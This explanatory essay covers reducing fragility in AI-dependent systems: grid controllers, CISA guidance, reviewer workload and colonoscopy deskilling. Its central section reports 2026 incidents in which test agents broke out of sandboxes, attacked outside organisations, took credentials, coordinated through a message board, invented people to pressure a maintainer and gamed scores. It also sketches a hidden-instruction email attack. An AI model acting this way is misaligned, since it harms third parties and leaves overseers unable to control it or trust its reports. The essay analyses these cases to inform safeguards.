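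A pilot was a reasonable first step, since digital equipment also helps companies find and repair faults, and nobody knew which devices they could do without. But the resulting strategy was voluntary too. The Department of Energy's *DOE Releases Strategy for Building Cyber-Resilient Energy Systems* (2022) presents it as guidance that encourages engineers to include cybersecurity technology early in a design, and each company still decides whether to remove any digital equipment.

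### Removing the path to the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory had already developed a method for making that decision, called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. The report number of the laboratory's *Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE)* dates from 2016, before the act. The method starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network.

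*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) sets out four phases. First, a team of engineers and security staff lists the events that would do the company the most damage and ranks them by consequence, with little regard to how likely an attack is. Second, the team maps every system that each event depends on. Third, it works out how an attacker would cause each event. Fourth, it tries to make the event impossible to cause through a computer.

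The method distinguishes "protections", which rule the event out, from "mitigations", which make it harder to cause, easier to detect or cheaper to recover from. The standard example of a protection is a float switch that physically cuts power to a computer-controlled pump when the liquid in a tank gets too high. An attacker who controls the computer and starts the pump then cannot make the tank overflow.

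Suppose a power company installs an AI controller at Alder, a fictional substation that supplies 30,000 homes through two transformers. The controller reads each transformer's load and temperature, and opens and closes breakers to divide the load between them. Its manufacturer updates it over the internet. The power company plans to install the same controller at 39 other substations later.

The Baltavia document scores events on how widely the attack spreads, how long the outage lasts and how far the company loses confidence in its equipment. Each gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, and the total is

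score = spread + 3 × duration + 2 × lost confidence

The highest possible score is 30. An outage of two to six hours gets 3 points for duration, and a longer one gets 5. The other points in this example are the kind of judgements a team would have to make.

| What the controller does | Spread | Duration | Lost confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens every breaker at Alder | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
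| Puts the whole load on one transformer until it is ruined | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| Opens every breaker at all 40 substations | 5 | 5 | 3 | 26 |

A crew can drive to the Alder substation and close its breakers in three hours, while replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. Open breakers at 40 substations would be much more serious, because ten crews would need 12 hours to visit them all.

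Engineers could protect each transformer with a thermal switch that disconnects it when it overheats. They would wire the switch directly to the breaker and give the controller no way to change its setting. An attacker could then cause an outage of about three hours at Alder but could not ruin the transformer this way, so the worst score for that substation would fall from 28 to 12. To protect all 40 substations at once, the company could remove the manufacturer's internet connection and have engineers install each update at one site before taking it to the others. The drawback is that security fixes would arrive later.

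The method can include adding a part, such as the thermal switch, if that part removes the software's ability to cause a particular kind of damage. The company could instead disconnect the AI from the breakers and let it only advise operators. That would close one path to the breakers but leave the operators' own remote access, which the attackers used in Ukraine. The thermal switch protects the transformer whichever path an attacker takes.

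The switch also works if there is no attacker and the model makes a mistake, so engineers do not have to predict how the AI might fail. They must still anticipate the consequence of a failure, and the protection can itself cause problems. A faulty thermal switch could disconnect a healthy transformer on the hottest day of the year. Freeman and colleagues therefore recommend a detailed review of costs and new risks before a company makes any such change.

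### What the 2025 guidance would remove

In the firmest advice of their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners wrote that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. CISA describes language models as mostly found in companies' business networks, where staff may use them on data exported from the plant, so most companies should need to change little to follow this advice.

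What counts as a safety decision is less clear than the wording suggests. Suppose an operator faces 200 alarms, and a language model summarises them but omits the one that shows pressure rising in a reactor. The model has not formally made a safety decision, but it has determined what she knows. The agencies recognise the danger of giving operators false information, and recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. To remove this risk, a company would also have to keep language models off the alarm screen.

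Several other recommendations would have companies avoid AI or limit its access and control. The agencies tell companies to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before they choose AI, and to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to it, such as a one-way link that physically cannot carry a command back. Such a link would suit forecasting and maintenance, which need readings from the plant but don't need to control it. The agencies also want companies to negotiate the right to switch off AI features that manufacturers build into equipment.

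Most of the remaining advice adds work: inventories, logs, audits, staff training, performance targets, simulated attacks and new incident plans. Some of this work is needed even to remove things, since a company cannot switch off an AI feature it does not know it has. But each new monitoring tool also adds a part to the system, which is the problem Perrow identified. Five of the companies that contributed to the guidance, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, sell security or monitoring products, so they stand to gain from advice that creates a need for such tools.

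The guidance states that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. A company could put a language model in charge of a safety system without breaking any rule in the document, although other laws and safety standards might forbid it.

### When people are too slow

Engineers have a strong argument against removing automation from a grid, because some faults develop faster than any person can react. Grids with a lot of solar, wind and battery power leave even less time to respond.

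In a conventional power station, the turbine and generator are heavy spinning machines. If another station suddenly fails, they slow down slightly, and the energy stored in their rotation covers part of the shortfall. The grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe, falls with their speed. The initial rate of fall is approximately

rate = 50 × d / (2H) hertz per second

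Here d is the missing share of power, and H is how many seconds the stored energy could supply the machines' full rated output. If a grid loses 5% of its power and H is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. Without any response, it would take four seconds to reach 49 hertz, where European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning machines, and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics that separate their rotation from the grid. If they lower H to 2 seconds, the same loss takes the frequency to 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds.

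An operator could not have diagnosed the fault and responded in time in either case. Grids therefore needed automatic responses long before they had much solar power. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that utilities automated some functions because people could not perform them fast enough. Returning these functions to purely manual control would make the grid more fragile.

A battery can respond quickly to changes in grid frequency without AI or a network connection. Its controller can measure the frequency locally and follow a fixed rule, such as supplying more power the further the frequency falls. Engineers can test this rule in advance. AI could still plan when to charge the battery, since that work is slower and people have time to check its proposals.

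Fixed rules can also cause failures. Thousands of separately designed batteries and solar installations can interact in unexpected ways, and settings that work on a windy night may be wrong on a sunny afternoon. A model that adjusts the settings as conditions change might prevent such failures. Engineers could keep much of this benefit by letting the model choose only among settings they have already tested, with a separate device enforcing the outer limits. Where that is too restrictive, they would have to show that the gain in stability outweighs the risk of new kinds of failure.

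The growth of small power sources also makes manual control a less practical fallback. Ukrainian crews could close breakers at about 50 substations, but no company could send people to balance the output of 100,000 rooftop solar systems. CISA recommends falling back on either manual control or traditional automation when an AI system fails. For the fastest functions, only traditional automation will work, so the company has to keep it installed and up to date. It also has to switch the AI off from time to time and run the older system under real conditions, because a fallback untested for years may fail when needed.

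## AI agents with live access to outside systems: the incidents of 2026

During 2026, agents being trained or tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks, although nobody had told them to. An agent with an internet connection can contact any computer that accepts outside traffic, so nobody can list everything it could affect in the way that an engineer at a power company can list every breaker a controller can open.

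### What an agent needs in order to work

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so that the model can write the next command. The agent also needs tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Credentials (passwords and digital keys) let those tools act in somebody's name. Memory, usually a set of files, carries notes from one step or session to the next. Network access determines which other computers the commands can reach.

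These interact, even though developers can limit each one separately. An agent with network access may find credentials that nobody gave it, which happened several times in 2026. If two agents can write to the same place, each gains access to part of the other's memory. A list of what the developer granted can therefore understate what the agent can do. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computer where commands should not affect anything outside it.

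### Sandboxes that were supposed to be sealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models' sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet. The agents used the service to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also used the service to leave each other messages, although each agent was supposed to work alone.

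OpenAI had missed a chance to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. When heavy use by agents brought the service down in early July, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how important the message board was. Engineers rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents again had both internet access and a message board.

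Over the following days the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In response to an alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face found no sign that its public models or datasets had changed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

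OpenAI had run the tests without the protections it gives customers and without the software that monitors a model's written reasoning. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. This is good evidence for added safeguards, but OpenAI obtained it after the attack, when it already understood what had happened. A hundredfold reduction can also leave many failures. If the failure rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, 100 of every 100,000 runs would still fail.

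OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the models with internet access, although Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had none.

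The company harmed most happened to share its name with the fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took the company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had reached the same conclusion and carried on. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review.

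Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a company that ran 5,000 tests a day could expect such a run about every five days. The true rate is probably higher, because the search missed a set of records in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

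### Internet access granted on purpose

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Within an hour of the first alert, staff ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access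 to the most capable models.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

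AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for its own cyber tests and those of its partners (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A sandbox should connect only to the model, and somebody should check this before each evaluation.

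Evaluators can return to testing AI agents offline, although agents in general have no settled earlier state to return to. Most of the cyber tests that Anthropic uses already ran without the internet, so evaluators know how to work that way. The main loss is realism, because a sealed test may underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model and an internet connection. Evaluators can recover some of that realism by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand. A service that fetches tools on request is riskier, as OpenAI learned, because it keeps a connection to the outside.

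### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending, a task that called for public information. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files, retrieved non-public data and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

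Nobody knew about the breach on the day it happened, so nobody switched anything off. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, then confirmed the flaw and began to secure the portal.

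The review found many more cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations worldwide and that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters revealed it. California's attorney general cited 80 incidents when the state sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

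At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and described the new precautions. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet improperly. This monitoring had enabled OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days, but the alarm evidently did not prevent the breach. For a question about medical spending, OpenAI could instead have given the agent downloaded copies of the published statistics. The agent would have missed anything newer or outside the collection, but it would have had no portal to attack.

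### Removing impossible tasks

Even when a connection is closed, a test's design can give agents a reason to look for one. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so continuing the attack did not help them.

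AISI found a similar fault in its own instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not finish without exceeding the task's limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the cause.

Anthropic examined the same problem in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's results and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models went nearly as far. The experiment covered only one model, in simulation, but the comparison supports removing defective environments instead of only watching for the behavior they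 produce. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic had withdrawn over 10% of its environments and reinstated each one only after repair.

Developers can also undo training with unusual precision. In February, Anthropic saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its scores, so it discarded three days of the model's training and resumed from a saved copy. This restored the earlier model exactly, whereas a power company that removes a digital controller has to rebuild the older arrangement.

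Tasks that a person has solved but no model has are worth keeping in a test, because they show when a model has gained a new ability. Evaluators can drop the tasks that nobody can show to be solvable.

### Taking away one of three properties

No outside attacker directed the agents in these incidents. Agents in ordinary use face another danger, data theft through planted instructions. They are vulnerable if they hold private data, read untrusted content and can send data out, a combination that the software developer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. He advised avoiding this combination, which means removing at least one of the three.

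Suppose Rosa, who runs a small building firm, has an email assistant that can read her contracts and bank statements, reads whatever arrives in her inbox, and sends replies by itself. A stranger writes to ask about a new kitchen and hides a line in the message telling the assistant to send him the firm's latest bank statement. The language model receives both this line and Rosa's instructions as text, and has no reliable way to tell which it should obey.

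She could install a filter that catches 95% of planted instructions. But if an attacker sends 100 different messages, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Removing one of the three properties stops the theft even when the filter fails.

If Rosa removes the private data, the assistant can answer from her public price list but can't mention the price she agreed with a customer in March. She could instead let it open only the file of the customer it is answering, so that a dishonest customer could steal only what he already knows. She would lose little if the assistant could identify senders reliably, but senders can forge email addresses. The assistant would also have to handle each message separately, because the other messages in the inbox are private too.

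To remove the untrusted content, she would have to limit the assistant to messages from her staff and a few suppliers. It would no longer handle enquiries from new customers, which may be the main reason she wanted it. The protection would also be incomplete, because a supplier can forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account.

If Rosa removes the assistant's ability to send messages, it writes drafts and she sends them. She loses the instant replies at night and has to check each draft. At 30 seconds each, 40 messages a day take 20 minutes, which is worth it to protect the firm's accounts. Checking 400 would take more than three hours, and she would probably start sending drafts unread. She would also need to block less obvious ways for data to leave, since opening a link or loading a picture from a website can send data to the website's owner.

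For a firm of this size, drafts are the best choice. A large company might prefer to restrict the data, because it can build a proper customer database but cannot read every reply.

Meta published a related "Rule of Two" in October 2025, under which an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session. Meta also widened the third property to include making changes as well as sending data. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. For the tasks the rule would restrict most, this exception adds a safeguard instead of removing a capability, and it works only if the supervisor has the time and information to refuse.

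### Which risks the rule leaves

An agent without private data can still do damage. If Rosa's assistant has only her public price list, a planted instruction could make it promise a stranger a kitchen for one dollar. An agent can also misread a request and delete the wrong files, with no attacker involved.

The incidents of 2026 expose a larger gap in Willison's rule, which protects what an owner entrusts to an agent but offers little protection to everyone else the agent can reach. The test agents started without any customer's private data, so a designer who applied the rule could have approved them even with an open internet connection. The agents then obtained credentials and private data from the organisations they attacked.

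It also assumes that a removed ability stays removed. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that was told to report its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed a benchmark's public instructions and uploaded the results to a public website, despite OpenAI's restrictions meant to block outside access. The benchmark's instructions were harmless, and nobody had planted them.

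### What the laboratories stopped and restarted

The developers responded to the incidents by pausing some of their own work. A pause is a temporary removal, and its effect depends on what has changed by the time the work resumes.

| What stopped | What happened next | What changed or stayed off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | Paused for two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Monitoring of written reasoning whenever its stronger models train or take tests with tools |
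| OpenAI's training and tool use with its most capable models, September | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days | Tighter limits on internet access, repaired software, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, July and August | Resumed by 31 August | No internet by default, explicit limits in the instructions, live monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer | Most training resumed by 31 August | Some environments still off, awaiting manual review or a better monitor |
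| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Postponed; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | More time to meet safety requirements |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. The September pause followed another failure, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

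Before restarting model training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents reached other systems and the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from the monitors. The exercise shows that "no internet access" depends on software, which can have flaws that agents are able to find and use.

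OpenAI resumed training while outside checks were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs.

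In November OpenAI added further safeguards. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also signed agreements giving four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its internal systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

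Reuters reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released its successor and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report from 24 November, adds that Anthropic had delayed a stage of training to strengthen security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

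The pauses removed little for long, because work resumed once engineers had added monitors and repaired sandboxes. Of the removals that outlasted the pauses, the tighter limits on internet access are the most important, because they apply to future tests and training. These limits do not cover ordinary products. Anthropic's new rules for partners exempt customers who use its models with the standard safeguards, and many of those customers need agents that can go online.

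### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported that month that under version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace.

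Under this argument, a pause by one developer alone is iatrogenic, a precaution that leaves the world less safe. Whether that is true depends on how much Anthropic's presence among the leading developers makes the others safer and how much it speeds them all up, and nobody has measured either effect. The argument is also much weaker for narrow pauses. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests for a few weeks in the summer without waiting for anyone else, and rivals could hardly have overtaken it as a result.

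These voluntary pauses are still a poor substitute for the pledge. In July and August, Anthropic decided what to stop and for how long after the damage was done. A pledge sets the conditions for a pause before a company knows what it will have to give up to keep it, which makes the pledge more valuable to outsiders and more tempting to drop.

A pause that bound every leading developer would resolve Anthropic's objection. The company said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Exame reported that neither company had announced such a limit by 24 November, although staff at both were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced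 ones.

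## Spare reviewing time and practised skill

In the British tests of July 2026, a software maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code. Maintainers can do this only if they have time to read the code and the skill to see what is wrong with it. Both are forms of slack, or spare capacity, which an organisation can use up without anyone deciding to. The fragilizing practice to remove here is the drive to keep everyone fully busy.

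### Why a busy reviewer falls behind

The simplest model of a queue shows what spare time is worth. Let u be the share of her time that a reviewer is busy. The average time a job waits before she starts it, measured in units of one average job, is

wait = u / (1 − u)

If a reviewer is busy 45% of the time, the wait is 0.8 times the average review time. If her work doubles, so that she is busy 90% of the time, the wait is 9 times the average review time. With reviews that take half an hour on average, the wait rises from about 25 minutes to four and a half hours. At 99% it would be nearly 50 hours, and at 100% the queue grows without limit.

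The wait rises so fast because jobs arrive in clusters. A reviewer uses her spare time to catch up after each cluster, and when she is busy 90% of the time, she has so little to spare that the next cluster often arrives before she has finished the last.

Taleb and Douady's up-and-down test shows that the same variation in load harms a reviewer with little spare time much more than one with plenty. Moving the load ten percentage points up and down from 45% makes the average wait 1.08 times the wait at a steady 45%. Around 85%, the ratio is 1.94.

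In the model, one reviewer takes jobs in the order they arrive. They arrive independently at a steady average rate, and most are short while a few are very long. No job leaves the queue unreviewed, and the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue gets. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise from 0.4 to 4.5. Sharing a queue shortens waits much more. When ten reviewers can each take any job and are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 0.7 instead of 9, though it climbs to nearly 10 if they are busy 99% of the time. Programmers can't always share reviews, because only a few people may know a particular part of the code.

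### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

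By the end, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many changes each as in early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total number of changes was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
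| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes without human review or a written human comment grew more than the percentages did, because the total also grew. For every 100 changes before the mandate, there were about 310 at the end. At the rates in the table, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number without a written human comment from 61 to about 245.

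Delays grew at first. At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took more than about 66 hours from the first draft to the end of the process. That figure fell in 2026 as the company let more changes skip the review queue and, late in the period, began letting some through with an AI review and automatic approval. The reviewers had not become faster. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

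The queue model leaves this out because real reviewers don't keep the same pace. Suppose the reviewer whose load has risen from 45% to 90% cuts each review from 30 minutes to 15. She is busy 45% of the time again, and the average wait falls to about 12 minutes, half the original wait. A manager who watches only the queue will think review has improved. At the company, the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

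Some of those silent approvals may have been sensible, since a person may have nothing to add when an AI reviewer has already checked a small change. But the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model.

The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools, so other firms may see less of this, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and finds that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout. For AI-written changes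 in general, the gap in human review was about eight percentage points and disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### What the merge and revert rates could miss

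The usual measures of quality at the company changed little. The share of changes that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A high merge rate and a low revert rate are weak evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary. The high merge rate may only mean that reviewers approve more readily. People revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault and trace it to that change, which can take years. Knight Capital's programmers broke the counter in Power Peg in 2005, but nothing happened until 2012, so a revert rate would not have included that mistake in the meantime.

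Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times the earlier number by one estimate, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Nobody can tell from the data whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. He and his colleagues checked whether developers who had merged an AI-written change were more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature, and found almost no difference. This is reassuring, but the check covered only two weeks and missed any fault that another developer repaired.

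Removing the output target might not have given reviewers their time back, because output hardly changed when the company announced it. Output rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. A limit on the number of changes waiting for review would work better, because developers who reached it would have to review somebody else's code before writing more of their own. Some features would arrive later, but the company could reduce this delay by deciding in advance which kinds of change may skip human review, as He and colleagues suggest, instead of leaving that decision to whoever is busiest.

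### Doctors working without their AI

A doctor who uses AI every day needs her unaided skill only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. She may lose that skill through lack of practice, and nobody will notice while the AI works.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, whether a colonoscopy was done with AI depended on the date of the examination. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the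 same 19 experienced doctors.

Before the introduction of AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the effect is real, about 60 in every 1,000 patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

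Whether AI caused the fall is less certain. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies almost doubled, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so the doctors may simply have hurried. If so, the centres lost spare reviewing time, the other kind of slack, and the doctors kept their skill.

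*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The two centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high for them. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient was practically the same in both periods. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

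### Does the skill come back?

A Norwegian trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the trial took it away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including adenomas.)

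| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

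The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would help a hospital that decides to stop using it. It would help less if the AI broke down without warning, because the doctors would then be in the same position as those in the Polish study.

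A third study, from Japan, followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in the colonoscopies they did without AI, and the others stayed about the same. Three years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. The researchers matched the patients but did not randomise them, so the groups may still have differed, though a gap that size needs an explanation.

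### What the AI adds while it is on

The evidence that AI raises detection is much stronger than the evidence that it erodes skill. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. Doctors using the product from the Polish study were 26% more likely to find an adenoma than doctors without AI, and those using the product from the Norwegian study were 15% more likely.

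Budzyń and colleagues point out a possible flaw in such trials. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that alternates between the two will exaggerate the benefit. In the study's own centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI and 22.4% when not using it, both below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced.

A large American study avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared veterans' hospitals and clinics randomly chosen to receive the software with others that had none. Over more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by four percentage points where doctors had AI and fell slightly where they did not, according to a summary by the AGA, a gastroenterologists' association, titled *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma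 detection in VA network, study finds*.

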